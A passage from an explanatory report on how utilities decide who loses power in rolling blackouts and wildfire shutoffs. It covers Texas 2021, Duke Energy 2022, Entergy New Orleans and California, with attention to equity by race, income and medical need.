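The utilities were largely unable to rotate the outages because they had planned for much smaller cuts and had too few feeders left to take a turn. FERC and NERC found that operators had to use some of the feeders they were supposed to hold back. (A later failure in the Carolinas involved faulty software.) ERCOT had also skipped its load-shedding drills that winter because of the pandemic. At 11:55 p.m. on February 17, it told utilities to restore all remaining customers.

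A gas facility was on the protected lists only if its owner had notified the utility, and most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed had no protection. Cutting their power reduced the fuel supply to power plants, which made the electricity shortage worse. The inquiry could not establish how many gas sites lost power this way, because the storm was also damaging the power lines that served them.

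Texas responded with Senate Bill 3, which requires load-shedding drills every summer and winter, rules for designating gas sites as critical, and information for households on how to apply for critical care status. Protecting gas sites should make the grid safer, but it also leaves fewer feeders to share the next round of outages.

### Downtown and East Austin

Photographs of a bright downtown Austin beside a dark East Austin led people to ask whether the city's utility, Austin Energy, had been fair. Skibell and Lee (2021), in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, analyzed figures from the utility for the morning of February 16. Citywide, 43 percent of customers had no power. The share was 8 percent downtown and between 62 and 77 percent in two East Austin ZIP codes that were historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents.

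But a handful of other areas, including some wealthy suburbs, had rates of 89 to 100 percent. Across the utility's whole territory, the reporters found no statistically significant correlation between income and outages.

Austin Energy attributed the differences to critical loads. Alison Silverstein, an independent energy consultant, told the reporters that ordinary customers who share a circuit with a hospital are "essentially freeloading", and that circuits without critical sites tend to serve more low-income residents. Local officials traced the lack of such sites in East Austin to segregation, which the city made formal in 1928. Critical loads are a plausible but incomplete explanation, since more than half of customers lost power in some ZIP codes with hospitals.

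Smaller circuits would let a utility keep the power on at a hospital without also keeping it on in thousands of homes around it. Smart meters could in principle do the same, but Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas, said the systems behind them could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day. A statewide emergency would have required millions of requests.

Other large utilities released less information. The head of Oncor, which serves Dallas, told legislators that outages had been split about evenly between the city's historically Black south and historically white north, but the company had no breakdown by ZIP code. The utilities in Houston and San Antonio declined to provide neighborhood figures.

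### Finding blackouts in satellite images

*The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses satellite measurements of nighttime light to study the outages. The Suomi NPP satellite records the brightness of the whole state once a night, in pixels about 450 meters across. The researchers matched these pixels to census block groups, which in Texas typically have fewer than 2,000 residents. Public outage data are available only by county, and a Texas county can have millions of residents.

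The researchers compared four nightly images from the storm, February 15 to 18, with a baseline of 397 from January 2020 to January 2021. They discarded 42 baseline images because strong moonlight can make a dim rural pixel look five to ten times brighter than normal. They also removed unpopulated pixels and unusual spikes in baseline brightness.

Clouds were a bigger problem, covering between 37 and 68 percent of pixels on each storm night. A fifth of pixels had no clear night, and more than a quarter had only one. The researchers averaged the clear nights available for each pixel.

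Snow caused the opposite error. It reflects so much light that Texas looked twice as bright during the blackouts as before them. For each county with snow, the researchers estimated how much the brightness of normally bright pixels had changed, and used the result to correct every pixel in the county. They then gave each pixel a z-score:

> z = (brightness during the storm − average baseline brightness) / standard deviation of baseline brightness

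A pixel that normally measures 50, with a standard deviation of 10, has a z-score of −2 if it drops to 30. To decide how large a drop meant an outage, the researchers tried 16 cutoffs between −3 and 0. For each cutoff, they estimated how many customers in each county had no power and compared those estimates with counts that the service PowerOutage.US collects from utilities. A cutoff of −1.6 gave the smallest errors, so the example pixel would count as dark at 34 or below. The researchers assumed that everyone living in a dark pixel had lost power.

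Since they had tuned the cutoff to the county counts, agreement with those counts proves little. Two other datasets were a better test. In 51 Austin ZIP codes, the satellite estimates for February 16 had a correlation of 0.94 with Austin Energy's numbers. The correlation is high partly because it compares numbers of customers, which tend to be high in both datasets for ZIP codes with many customers. The citywide figures were also close, with 36 percent of customers without power in the satellite estimate and 40 percent in the city's report.

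In Houston, the researchers compared the satellite results for each square kilometer with readings from more than 10,000 voltage sensors run by the company GridMetrics. The sensors had recorded an outage in 88.8 percent of the squares that the satellite method marked as dark (its precision). The method found 73.4 percent of the squares where sensors had recorded an outage (its recall).

Missed outages would distort a comparison between groups if they were more common in some neighborhoods than others. The researchers found no correlation between their errors and a county's share of minority or low-income residents. This is reassuring at the county level, but the main results concern much smaller areas.

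### Who lost power

Shah and colleagues ranked block groups by their share of minority residents and divided the population into fifths. In the fifth with the largest minority share, 33 percent of people lost power, compared with 18 to 19 percent in predominantly white areas. Outages varied little by income, with 22 to 24 percent of people losing power in every income fifth.

Part of the racial gap reflects where people live. Outages were most common in the south and east of the state, where minority and low-income populations are larger. The researchers therefore ran regressions that accounted for differences between counties. In one, each extra percentage point of minority residents was associated with about 1 percent higher odds of an outage. At that rate, a block group with 60 percent minority residents would have about 1.6 times the odds of one with 10 percent. Each extra $10,000 of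 median income was associated with 7.8 percent higher odds, the opposite of what most people would expect.

The link between race and predicted risk also depended on income. In low-income areas, the risk hardly changed with race. In the wealthiest areas, it was 30 to 35 percent where residents were predominantly white and 70 to 80 percent where the minority share was high. The last figure is more than twice the average for any fifth of the population and probably describes few real places, so it is better evidence that risk rose with minority share in wealthy areas than of how much it rose. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that utilities simply cut off the poor.

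Block groups with at least one critical facility had 16 percent lower odds of an outage, which would reduce a 25 percent risk to about 22 percent. That difference is far too small for protected feeders to account for the racial gap. But this test probably understates how much the exemptions mattered, because block groups are a poor substitute for feeders. A hospital's feeder may serve only part of the hospital's block group and extend into several others. The regressions also had no data on which feeders the utilities were holding back for the automatic relays. Customers on those feeders had similar protection for as long as the utilities could keep to the rule.

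### Why the first estimate was so much larger

Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues (2021), including Shah, had published an early version of the satellite analysis, *Frozen Out in Texas*, in April 2021. It reported a much bigger difference: 47 percent of people in areas with a high minority share had lost power, compared with 10 to 11 percent in predominantly white areas. A UMass Amherst press release, *Frozen Out* (2021), led with the fourfold difference, and the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity* (2023) still repeated it two years after the storm.

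The later paper reduced the ratio to less than two. It does not explain the change, but comparing it with the technical appendix that the Rockefeller Foundation published with the first analysis suggests several reasons.

| | April 2021 analysis | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 monthly averages | 397 nightly images, less 42 with strong moonlight |
| Snow correction | One ratio per county | A regression for each county with snow |
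| Cutoff for an outage | −2 | −1.6, tuned to county outage counts |
| Correlation with county outage counts | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Lost power, high minority share | 47% | 33% |
| Lost power, predominantly white | 10–11% | 18–19% |
| Effect of a critical facility on the odds | 0–6% lower | 16% lower |

The baseline probably mattered a good deal. Averaging a month of images smooths out most of the ordinary variation between nights, so six monthly averages differ from one another much less than single nights do. A moderate dip over a few storm nights can then produce an extreme z-score when measured against that small spread. The snow correction may also have added errors, because dividing a whole county's brightness by one ratio overcorrects the places that snow brightened least and could make them look dark.

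Carvallo and colleagues acknowledged that their method produced false positives and tended toward extremes. It did well in counties where more than half of customers had lost power and worse where outages were moderate. A method like that will tend to exaggerate differences between groups. (The two correlations in the table are not strictly comparable, because the first uses logarithms and a single morning's outage counts.)

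The racial gap remained in the more careful 2023 analysis, but at less than half its original ratio. The 2021 analysis found that the racial difference was largest in poor areas, where people in places with a high minority share were about four times as likely to lose power. In the 2023 regressions, the difference almost disappears in poor areas and is largest in rich ones. The 2023 figures have much better support and are better to cite than the earlier 47 percent.

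### Surveys, phones and repairs

Surveys found an even smaller gap. A University of Houston survey cited by Shah and colleagues found that 72 percent of Latino and African American respondents had lost power, compared with 66 percent of white respondents. But the two methods measure different things. A survey can count everyone who lost power at any time that week. About 70 percent of Texans did, for an average of 42 hours in total, according to the National Center for Disaster Preparedness. The satellite passed over at around 1 a.m., so it was much more likely to detect a home that was dark for three days than one that was dark for an hour.

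Both results could therefore be right if minority households had longer outages and only slightly more of them. Research at Columbia and Stanford, which the center summarizes, supports this. The odds of going at least 24 hours in a row without power were 1.7 times as high for Black households as for white households.

Studies disagree more about income. GridMetrics' sensors, like the satellite averages, showed similar outage rates at all income levels. But *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* (Lee et al., 2022) found that the hardest-hit parts of Harris County, which includes Houston, were poorer. It identified 106 of the county's 786 census tracts as badly affected because activity there fell very low. Median income in those tracts was $40,853, compared with $56,429 for the county, and the median Black share of the population was 20 percent, compared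 with 12 percent.

Low activity is an indirect sign of an outage. In *Understanding the disparate impacts of the 2021 Texas winter storm*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2024) considered phone location data too uncertain to use during the blackouts, because phones run out of charge. They used satellite images for those days instead, but only the February 16 image was clear enough over Harris County, so the satellite results for Houston depend heavily on a single moment. They found the clearest differences between population groups in how much longer people stayed at home on February 13 and 14, before any load shedding.

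*Equitable community resilience* (Nejat, Solitare et al., 2022) looked at how quickly counties recovered. Between February 18 and 21, when about 10 percent of outages remained, counties with lower incomes had more of their outages left to fix. So did counties with smaller white populations, though that result was only borderline significant. By noon on February 20, utilities had restored power to over 99.6 percent of affected households in Collin County, which has the state's highest median income, and less than 48 percent in Nacogdoches County, which has one of the lowest.

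By then, ERCOT had already told utilities to restore power to everyone. The remaining outages were mostly due to ice damage and equipment that crews had to reset by hand, so these results reflect repairs more than the utilities' choices about which feeders to cut. Some of the disagreement over income may come from this difference in timing.

### Ordered cuts and storm damage

Satellite images can't distinguish a feeder that an operator switched off from one that ice brought down. None of the neighborhood studies could separate the two, so none of them shows that utilities' choices caused the racial gap. Shah and colleagues say they are measuring a disparity, not explaining it. They list several possible causes, including biased decisions about which customers to disconnect, years of underinvestment in local equipment, and failures on the high-voltage network.

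Within counties, snow on the ground had almost no association with outages. This is weak evidence against local storm damage as the main cause, because ice can break a line where little snow has settled, and old equipment can fail in the cold without snow or ice.

Texas's utility commission said in March 2021 that it was starting to investigate who had lost power and why. Matching utilities' switching records to maps of their feeders would answer much of that question, since the records should show which feeders operators opened and for how long.

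### Who the outages harmed

Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the state health department attributed 246 deaths in 77 counties to the storm. Of these, 161 were from exposure to extreme cold, 25 from existing illnesses that the storm made worse (for example by disrupting dialysis or oxygen treatment), 22 from road accidents, 19 from carbon monoxide, 10 from fires and 9 from injuries such as falls. Most of those who died of hypothermia, 125 people, were aged 60 or over.

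Cold killed more than six times as many people as interrupted treatment did. Even if utilities had kept and followed a complete register of homes with medical equipment, it would have missed many older people whose only medical need was a warm room. Power at home would not have been enough for everyone on dialysis either. E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts* reports that many dialysis centers closed during the outages.

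The official count is probably too low. The department relied on death certificates, surveillance forms and informal reports that it could verify, so it would miss a death that nobody linked to the storm (The Texas Tribune, 2022). BuzzFeed News (2021) instead used national records of weekly deaths to estimate how many more people had died than expected. Its best estimate for the week ending February 20 was 702, with a range from 426 to 978 (KUT, 2021). Neither number measures deaths from load shedding alone, because both include other deaths, such as those on icy roads, and neither separates homes that utilities disconnected from homes that lost power to damage.

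People who stayed in unheated homes took risks to keep warm. According to figures collected by the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, 26 percent of them used a gas oven or cooktop for heat, 8 percent used a grill or smoker indoors, and 5 percent brought in an outdoor propane heater. More than 1,400 people went to emergency rooms with carbon monoxide poisoning, and 42 percent of them were children. Black, Hispanic and Asian Texans make up 57 percent of the population but accounted for 72 percent of the poisonings. This gap reflects differences in who lost power, for how long, and what other heat sources they had, but the data do not show how much each contributed.

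Even if rich and poor neighborhoods lost power equally often, poorer Texans probably suffered more. Public health experts told Skibell and Lee that poorer Texans are more likely to live in old homes that cool quickly, and are less able to pay to leave them. No study described here linked the length of individual households' outages to their health afterward, so the size of this difference is unknown.

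Skibell and Lee interviewed two families in an affordable housing complex in southeast Austin. On the second day without power, one tenant took her 13-year-old son to stay with her mother across town. She came back to find water from a burst pipe upstairs pouring through the light fixture. In another block, a couple and their nine-year-old daughter had no relatives to stay with. Weeks later, they were still living in their apartment without a usable kitchen while workers replaced the walls.

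## Rotating outages in the Carolinas and New Orleans, 2021 to 2025

Texas utilities could barely rotate their outages in 2021 because the shortage was so deep. Duke Energy had an easier task in the Carolinas on December 24, 2022, when it needed to cut about 5 percent of demand for roughly four hours. It had plenty of feeders to rotate the outages among and software to manage the rotation, but the software failed, and some customers lost power for more than ten hours. In New Orleans, bad data led to a far larger cut than necessary in February 2021, and in May 2025 operators had too little time to use their list. In all these events, the software followed fixed rules, and no learned model chose the feeders.

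### How utilities build and run a rotation list

Most decisions about who loses power come long before the emergency. Entergy, which supplies New Orleans and much of Louisiana, assigns every feeder to a class each year by how important its customers are to public safety. Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) describes the intended sequence. The company first calls on businesses whose contracts allow it to interrupt their supply, if there is time to give the agreed notice. Its distribution control room then uses a software tool to rotate outages among feeders, starting with the least critical. If the tool is unavailable, operators pick feeders by hand. Entergy practices this twice a year.

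Duke had used a similar program, the Rotational Load Shed tool, since 2017, with each outage lasting 15 to 30 minutes. Its executives testified to North Carolina regulators that homes and small businesses lose power first and that Duke cuts power to hospitals and nursing homes only as a last resort, according to the news site NC Policy Watch.

A list like this is fair only if the outages move down it. Suppose a shortage lasts four hours and a utility divides its feeders into eight equal groups, each taking a half-hour turn. Every group loses half an hour, so its place on the list hardly matters. If the program freezes after the first cut, the group at the top of the list loses all four hours and the other seven lose nothing. The undelivered energy is the same in both cases, but the Gini coefficient of hours lost rises from 0 to 0.88.

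### Duke Energy, December 24, 2022

Duke ran short because power plants froze, purchases from other utilities fell through and its demand forecasts were too low. The forecasting models relied on past behavior, and they had little data from holiday weekends with high winds and extreme cold. Demand exceeded the forecast by 8 to 10 percent at Duke Energy Carolinas and by 4 to 5 percent at Duke Energy Progress, the company's two utilities in the region, according to an issue brief by the research institute PSE (2023). The forecast errors affected how many people lost power but did not determine who lost it.

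The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report* (2023) gives a timeline of the failure. At Duke Energy Carolinas, the tool cut 400 MW at 6:27 a.m. and another 600 MW around 7:00. It failed at 7:54, when operators asked it to cut 300 MW more. At Duke Energy Progress, it cut 600 MW at 6:50 and stopped responding seven minutes later, as it tried to restore power. Operators there disabled it and made further cuts by hand, including about 111 MW on the high-voltage network. Duke said in its North Carolina testimony, which gives some different times, that 234 feeders were off before the tool stopped and that workers had manually switched off 269 by 8 a.m.

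Duke had tested the tool as recently as December 12, but only in simulation, because a test on the live grid would have meant real outages. The simulated cuts were also smaller than those Duke needed on December 24. The fault came from a software update that caused problems between the tool and other Duke programs.

Restoring power was slow without the tool. Operators had to identify feeders that the previous day's winds had brought down and confirm that crews had repaired them. They then reconnected customers one section at a time to avoid straining the grid. The order to cut power ended at about 10 a.m., but the last customers did not get power back until 4 p.m. Those extra hours did not relieve the shortage, so reducing them would have required no trade-off between fairness and efficiency.

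About 500,000 customers lost power across the two states. Duke Energy's *Media Statement* (2022) that morning described outages of 15 to 30 minutes, though it warned that the timing might vary. In South Carolina, the cuts affected 94,893 customers for an average of just under three hours, almost six times the longest planned outage. Axios reported in *Duke Energy is sorry it ruined your Christmas* (2023) that some customers got their power back after 15 minutes. In rural Bladen County, North Carolina, many who lost power at about 7 a.m. were still without it in the early afternoon, according to Jones, a local reporter.

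Duke made the long outages harder to cope with by sending wrong restoration times. It first estimated 15 minutes, then 30 to 60, and finally the end of the day. A family that expects heat in 15 minutes has little reason to leave for a relative's house, and someone running a medical device on a battery may put off looking for another source of power.

The burden also depended on which company supplied a home. Shortly after 5 a.m., a 501 MW plant that supplied municipal utilities failed. Duke had no practical way to cut off those utilities' customers quickly enough, so it kept them connected throughout, which deepened the shortage for its own customers. Duke did curtail five wholesale feeders, but for other reasons. It also did not use its residential demand response programs that morning. These programs reduce electricity use in participating homes, for example by adjusting smart thermostats,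 without cutting off a whole street.

### New Orleans, February 2021

The storm that blacked out Texas also led the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which manages the grid from Louisiana to Manitoba, to order power cuts across its southern region. Entergy New Orleans had to cut 26 MW on the evening of Mardi Gras. A week later, its executives told the city council they had cut 81 MW, according to The Lens' *‘Seething and bewildered’* (2021). In March, the company raised the figure to 105 MW, about four times what MISO had required, according to the New Orleans City Council's *Entergy New Orleans Notifies Council That Mardi Gras Blackout Now Even Larger* (2021).

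Council members asked why certain neighborhoods had lost power. Entergy officials said that an automated program picks low-priority feeders, but they could not explain the excess outages. "The computer systems did what they did," said David Ellis, the chief executive of Entergy New Orleans.

More than 18,000 people lost power unnecessarily for nearly two hours. *Council President Moreno to Open Proceedings for Potential Penalties Against Entergy* (New Orleans City Council, 2021) lists likely reasons, which the council's advisers found in April. Entergy had mislabeled feeders in its computer system and misjudged how much demand lay behind several substations. Because of a faulty classification system, it also did not know that some feeders served critical customers, including equipment that the city's water and sewer agency needed. Entergy later acknowledged errors in the program and said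 it had corrected them.

These mistakes made the cut too large and undermined the exemptions. A rule that protects water pumps fails if the database puts the pumps on the wrong feeder. The excess showed up in the total, so the council could find it by comparing two numbers. An error that switched off the wrong neighborhood while cutting exactly 26 MW would have been much harder to notice.

### New Orleans, May 2025

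The cut on May 25, 2025 had a different cause. Other parts of the region had enough electricity, but the grid could not safely carry it into southeast Louisiana. A tornado had damaged a major transmission line in March, and MISO counted eight generating units on forced outage and four on planned outage. MISO's models showed that losing one more line could start a chain of failures.

At 4:20 p.m., MISO told Entergy to shed 500 MW of load in the New Orleans and Slidell areas, without naming substations. Entergy had expected to relieve the problem by rerouting power, a plan that MISO had supported until that afternoon. Entergy asked about the plan again and learned at 4:25 that it would not work. It also found that it could not cut power in Slidell, where another utility, Cleco, controls the feeders.

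Operators in Entergy's control room could not use their rotation tool, which in any case listed less than 500 MW of load for the area. They began choosing feeders by hand at 4:33, excluding priority customers, and had cut 75 MW by 4:39. Entergy's transmission operators judged this too slow, told the control room operators to stop, and began opening high-voltage breakers, each of which can disconnect many feeders at once.

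The transmission operators used only three criteria to choose locations: relieving the overloaded line as much as possible, how many megawatts each breaker would cut, and avoiding areas where a cut would make the problem worse. The final cut was 209 MW in New Orleans and 249 MW elsewhere in Louisiana. About five sixths of the total bypassed the feeder classes that Entergy updates every year, and Entergy's account mentions sparing priority customers only in the first 75 MW.

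The immediate danger passed at 4:53. Entergy began restoring power at 6:03 and finished at 10:41 p.m. It describes no rotation in between.

About 100,000 customers lost power, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025). In New Orleans, the outages were mainly in Lakeview, Gentilly and Treme, and residents had three minutes' warning, according to Axios' *New Orleans council to grill Entergy on rolling blackouts* (2025). Lakeview is mostly white and fairly prosperous, while Treme is historically Black, so the affected neighborhoods alone do not suggest a simple demographic pattern.

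The effects of engineering criteria are not random, even though the criteria contain no information about income or race. If the same line became overloaded again, opening the same breakers would probably relieve it most, and the same neighborhoods would lose power. Entergy wrote that it would take the same steps in the same circumstances. This is a practical example of the network position problem, with operators rather than a solver looking for the most effective cut.

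Businesses with interruptible contracts should have been the first to lose power, but they were not. Entergy Louisiana's *May 25 Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to state regulators, attributes this to a lack of time to call on them, or on demand response, before cutting power to other customers. A state commissioner, Eric Skrmetta, suggested that sparing industrial customers might have broken the rules, according to The Center Square's *Louisiana utility regulators to subpoena MISO officials about load shedding*. The result is hard to defend as fair, since households that had agreed to nothing lost power before companies that had signed contracts allowing it. However, interrupting a factory would have helped only if the factory was in the right part of the grid. The utilities had known for at least 48 hours that the system was strained, so they could have called on these customers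 earlier.

### Customers who depend on medical equipment

After the 2022 outages, Duke acknowledged that customers on its medical alert list live on practically every circuit, as PSE notes. Duke could not protect them by exempting their feeders, because almost none would be left to cut. Entergy's classes also apply to whole feeders, and its 2025 report does not mention people who use medical equipment at home.

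Rotation is the main protection for these households because it can keep each outage shorter than a battery lasts. When rotation fails, people who planned around the promised outage length are in the most danger.

Neither company gave useful warnings, which could also have helped. On December 21, Duke alerted medical and critical-care facilities to possible outages from wind, but it did not tell customers about the load shedding until an hour after it began, partly because text messages take several hours to arrange. More than a third of Duke's North Carolina customers have low incomes, and PSE notes that they were less likely to be able to afford a warm place to stay. The published accounts of the Duke and Entergy outages give no sign that either company made special arrangements for medically dependent households once the cuts began.

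### What the utilities changed

Duke installed a software patch and tested it, again in simulation. This leaves some of the old risk in place unless the simulation includes cuts as large as a real emergency requires and all the programs the tool depends on. The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff recommended that Duke map those dependencies, warn customers before cutting their power, and use its residential programs in emergencies. In a January 2026 application to the federal government, Duke Energy listed residential demand response among its measures to avoid cuts, along with curtailing large customers and lowering voltage by 5 percent. A short-term federal order in September 2026 also let it call on backup generators as a last resort (U.S. Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026)).

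Entergy plans to contact interruptible customers when forecasts show tight conditions, train staff to handle vague orders, and add more of Cleco's equipment to its grid model. It has also asked MISO to name suitable substations when ordering a cut, so that Entergy's distribution staff could choose feeders by priority even in a local emergency. The *May 25 Outage After Action Report* (2025), by the Louisiana consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, summarizes recommendations from Entergy, MISO and state regulatory staff, which mostly concern emergency procedures, modeling, transmission and communication. The city council's investigation of the 2021 blackout was still open in July 2025, when it included a resolution on load-shedding protocols, according to a docket list kept by the Alliance.

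Most of these changes make outages rarer or shorter, which would help everyone. They do not require either company to check whether the same customers keep losing power.

### What an audit by income and race would need

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the Duke or Entergy cuts by income or race, so the public record doesn't show whether they fell evenly across those groups. Unlike researchers who rely on satellite images, utilities already have most of the evidence needed to find out.

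| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Switching logs, with the time and reason for each operation | Which outages the utility ordered and which came from damage |
| Map of customers to feeders on the day | Who was behind each switch |
| Smart-meter outage data | How long each home was dark, including homes restored in sections |
| Priority class of every feeder, including those not cut | Who could have lost power but did not |
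| Census data, bill-assistance records and medical alert lists | Income, race and medical need |

An auditor should compare the customers who lost power with all customers and, separately, with customers on feeders the utility was allowed to cut. Suppose prosperous areas have more hospitals, so their feeders are exempt. A comparison among eligible feeders might find no bias, because the bias came from the exemptions. The comparison with all customers would reveal it, and making both comparisons would show where in the process it arose.

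The audit should count customers and also report the total hours lost and the longest continuous outage. For Duke, it should separate the hours before the order ended from those after. A gap in the earlier hours would point to the list or the stalled tool, and a gap in the later hours to the sequence in which crews restored power.

Chance makes small audits unreliable because everyone on a feeder loses power together. Suppose 30 of a utility's 100 feeders serve mainly low-income areas and the utility cuts 20 at random. On average, six of the 20 will be low-income feeders, but about 9 percent of random draws will include nine or more. Finding nine would therefore be weak evidence of bias, even if those feeders served tens of thousands of people. If five separate events each had nine, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than one in a thousand. Auditors need records from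 many events in a consistent format.

High-voltage cuts like those of May 2025 are harder to audit, because opening a random selection of breakers might not have relieved the line. The auditor would need a model of the grid to find other combinations that would have worked equally well, and could then check whether the operators' choice fell more heavily on poor or minority neighborhoods than the alternatives would have. If every workable combination affected the same neighborhoods, the remedy would be a new transmission line or local batteries.

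Privacy is a reasonable concern, especially for medical records, but a utility can match the data internally and publish only group totals. Regulators can require this. After the May 2025 outage, the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *9 Major Questions About The May 25 Load Shedding Event* (2025) urged regulators to make utilities explain how they choose which areas lose power. Publishing the criteria would help, but only the switching records can show whether operators followed them.

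## Wildfire power shutoffs in California

California's utilities cut power during shortages, as those in Texas and the Carolinas did, but they also cut it when supply is ample, because a live line that touches a tree or dry ground in a high wind can start a fire. Power equipment causes less than 10 percent of the state's reported wildfire ignitions but caused nine of its twenty most destructive fires, according to *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (Greenough, Murakami and colleagues, 2025).

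The utilities began these "public safety power shutoffs" in the early 2010s and greatly expanded them after the Camp Fire of 2018. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), whose equipment started that fire, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter, and fires in 2017 and 2018 cost it about $30 billion. In 2019 PG&E cut power to about 2.7 million customers. Burrows, McConnell and colleagues, in *De-energization as maladaptation*, point out that earlier cost-benefit studies of shutoffs counted the money utilities stood to lose from fires but left out the health effects on people without power.

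Outages from wildfire shutoffs are harder to spread among customers than outages from supply shortages. When supply is short across a whole region, cutting 10 MW on one feeder usually helps as much as cutting 10 MW on another, so a utility can rotate the outages. But a line through a windy canyon stays dangerous to run until the wind drops, and cutting power to a different line doesn't reduce that danger. Crews must also inspect the line before they switch it back on.

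### Thresholds and optimizers

Utilities typically switch off every power line whose fire risk exceeds a set threshold, as Kody, West and Molzahn explain in *Sharing the Load* (2022). They apply this rule to each line separately. The risk depends on wind, temperature, rain and how easily the vegetation burns, and on the line's voltage, length and condition.

Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald proposed an alternative in 2021, a conventional optimizer that considers the whole network at once. In the version that Kody and colleagues use, the solver must

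> minimize α × (share of demand lost) + (1 − α) × (share of fire risk left on the grid)

α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the operator cares about outages relative to fires. (It is unrelated to the alpha in alpha-fairness.) At α = 0.6, shutting off a line is worthwhile if it removes at least 1.5 percent of the network's fire risk for each 1 percent of demand lost. At α = 0.3, shutting it off needs to remove only 0.43 percent.

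Suppose three lines carry most of a network's wildfire risk. Line 1 carries 30 percent, and nobody loses power if it is shut off because other lines can carry its load. Line 2 also carries 30 percent, but it feeds a city with a quarter of all demand. Line 3 carries 10 percent and feeds a village with 1 percent of demand. If the utility shuts off every line above a 20 percent risk threshold, it cuts lines 1 and 2, which removes 60 percent of the risk but leaves a quarter of demand unserved. At α = 0.6, the optimizer instead cuts lines 1 and 3, which removes 40 percent of the risk and leaves only 1 percent of demand unserved.

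The optimizer's plan may well be better, since blacking out a city is a serious harm. But the village loses power even though its line is the safest of the three, while the city keeps a line that would have been shut off under the threshold. Remote places are especially likely to lose power this way because risk models add up the danger along a line's whole length. Every time, shutting off a long line to a small settlement removes a lot of risk and interrupts little demand.

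### Who has lost power

So far, California's shutoffs have mostly affected places that are better off than average. Burrows and colleagues matched maps of all 23 shutoffs between October 2021 and September 2024 to census block groups. The Social Vulnerability Index, on which higher scores mean more vulnerable, averaged 0.41 in the affected block groups, 0.36 in those where a shutoff coincided with extreme heat, and 0.51 in those with no shutoffs. Ptak and colleagues found that in PG&E's 2019 shutoffs, Hispanic residents and households in poverty were less likely than others to live in the affected zones, though older adults were more likely to.

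This is good evidence against the expectation that utilities cut off the poor first, but it does not show that the burden was light or evenly spread. The 23 shutoffs affected about 172,600 customers in only 2.9 percent of the state's block groups. A third of those block groups had more than one shutoff in three years, and the hardest hit had eight. Full restoration took at least a day in 21 of the 23 shutoffs.

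The pattern was also different on hot days. During six of the shutoffs, some customers were without power when the temperature was 32°C (about 90°F) or higher, and in September 2024 it reached 43°C. In the 45 block groups affected, 24 percent of residents were 65 or older, compared with 16 percent in places without shutoffs. About 10 percent lived in mobile homes, compared with 3 percent. Older people and mobile-home residents are both at high risk in heat. In Maricopa County, Arizona, mobile-home residents are 5 percent of the population but accounted for nearly 30 percent of indoor heat deaths in one study that Burrows and colleagues cite. The California hot-day shutoffs affected only an estimated 5,500 customers, so a few more events could change these percentages considerably.

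Planned shutoffs have become rarer since 2019, partly because utilities now also prevent fires with "fast-trip" settings, which automatically cut power to a line, sometimes in less than a second, when something touches it or a fault occurs. Fast trips now affect far more customers than planned shutoffs do and come with much less warning. Burrows and colleagues knew of no public data for studying who loses power this way, so the favorable figures above cover only planned shutoffs, which are a shrinking part of the problem.

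### Customers who depend on medical equipment

The median power shutoff in California between 2013 and 2019 lasted 86 hours, while backup batteries for medical equipment generally last less than 12, and an oxygen concentrator often runs for only three or four hours on its battery (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026, *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization*). A battery can last through a rotating outage, but an 86-hour shutoff would require more than twenty charges of a four-hour battery.

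California identifies these customers mainly through a discount program. Utilities must sell extra electricity and gas at their lowest residential rate to households with certain medical needs. Qualifying conditions include reliance on life-support equipment, life-threatening illness, multiple sclerosis, paralysis and a compromised immune system, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Medical Baseline*. The extra allowance is typically up to 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, and income does not affect eligibility (MCE's *Medical Baseline Allowance*). Enrolled customers also get targeted shutoff warnings, so a list designed for billing now helps determine who is warned.

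Nobody knows what share of eligible people are on that list. In July 2021 it included 464,737 customers, or 2.7 percent of all customers of the state's four large investor-owned utilities, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution E-5169* (2021), a draft decision on enrollment. PG&E argued that it could not set a numerical target because it did not know how many customers were eligible. But PG&E's own study had found that two thirds of eligible customers did not know the program existed, which suggests that many are not on the list.

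The paperwork probably keeps some people out too. A PG&E applicant must ask a doctor to complete part of the form, and most customers must get another signature every other year to renew. During the pandemic, California's utilities suspended the certification requirement. Enrollment at Southern California Edison rose 6 percent in 2020, and the company said the suspension might be the reason. Some of the new enrollees may not have been eligible, so the increase doesn't measure how many sick people the form had deterred.

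The draft decision rejected PG&E's position and set the electric utilities growth targets of 7, 8 and 9 percent over three years. Meeting these targets would raise enrollment from 2.7 to about 3.4 percent of customers. Disability advocates had asked for 10 percent a year, but the commission saw no evidence that this was achievable. PG&E also built a statistical model to find customers who are probably eligible but not enrolled, and to direct outreach to them. This use of prediction favors vulnerable households, although each still needs a doctor's signature to enroll.

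For comparison, *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes a survey that included 77 households with someone dependent on powered medical equipment. Only 40 percent said that person was registered with a utility for outage warnings. These households were also more likely than others to have low incomes (57 versus 36 percent). The sample is small and from another state.

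PG&E aims to send alerts 48 hours ahead, 24 hours ahead and just before it cuts power, if the weather allows. That gives people time to charge equipment, or to leave if they have somewhere to go and a way to get there. PG&E has also paid the California Foundation for Independent Living Centers to contact some customers at risk of long shutoffs and supply them with backup batteries. The batteries provide power during a shutoff, which alerts can't do, but they only help households the program reaches.

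### Measured effects on health

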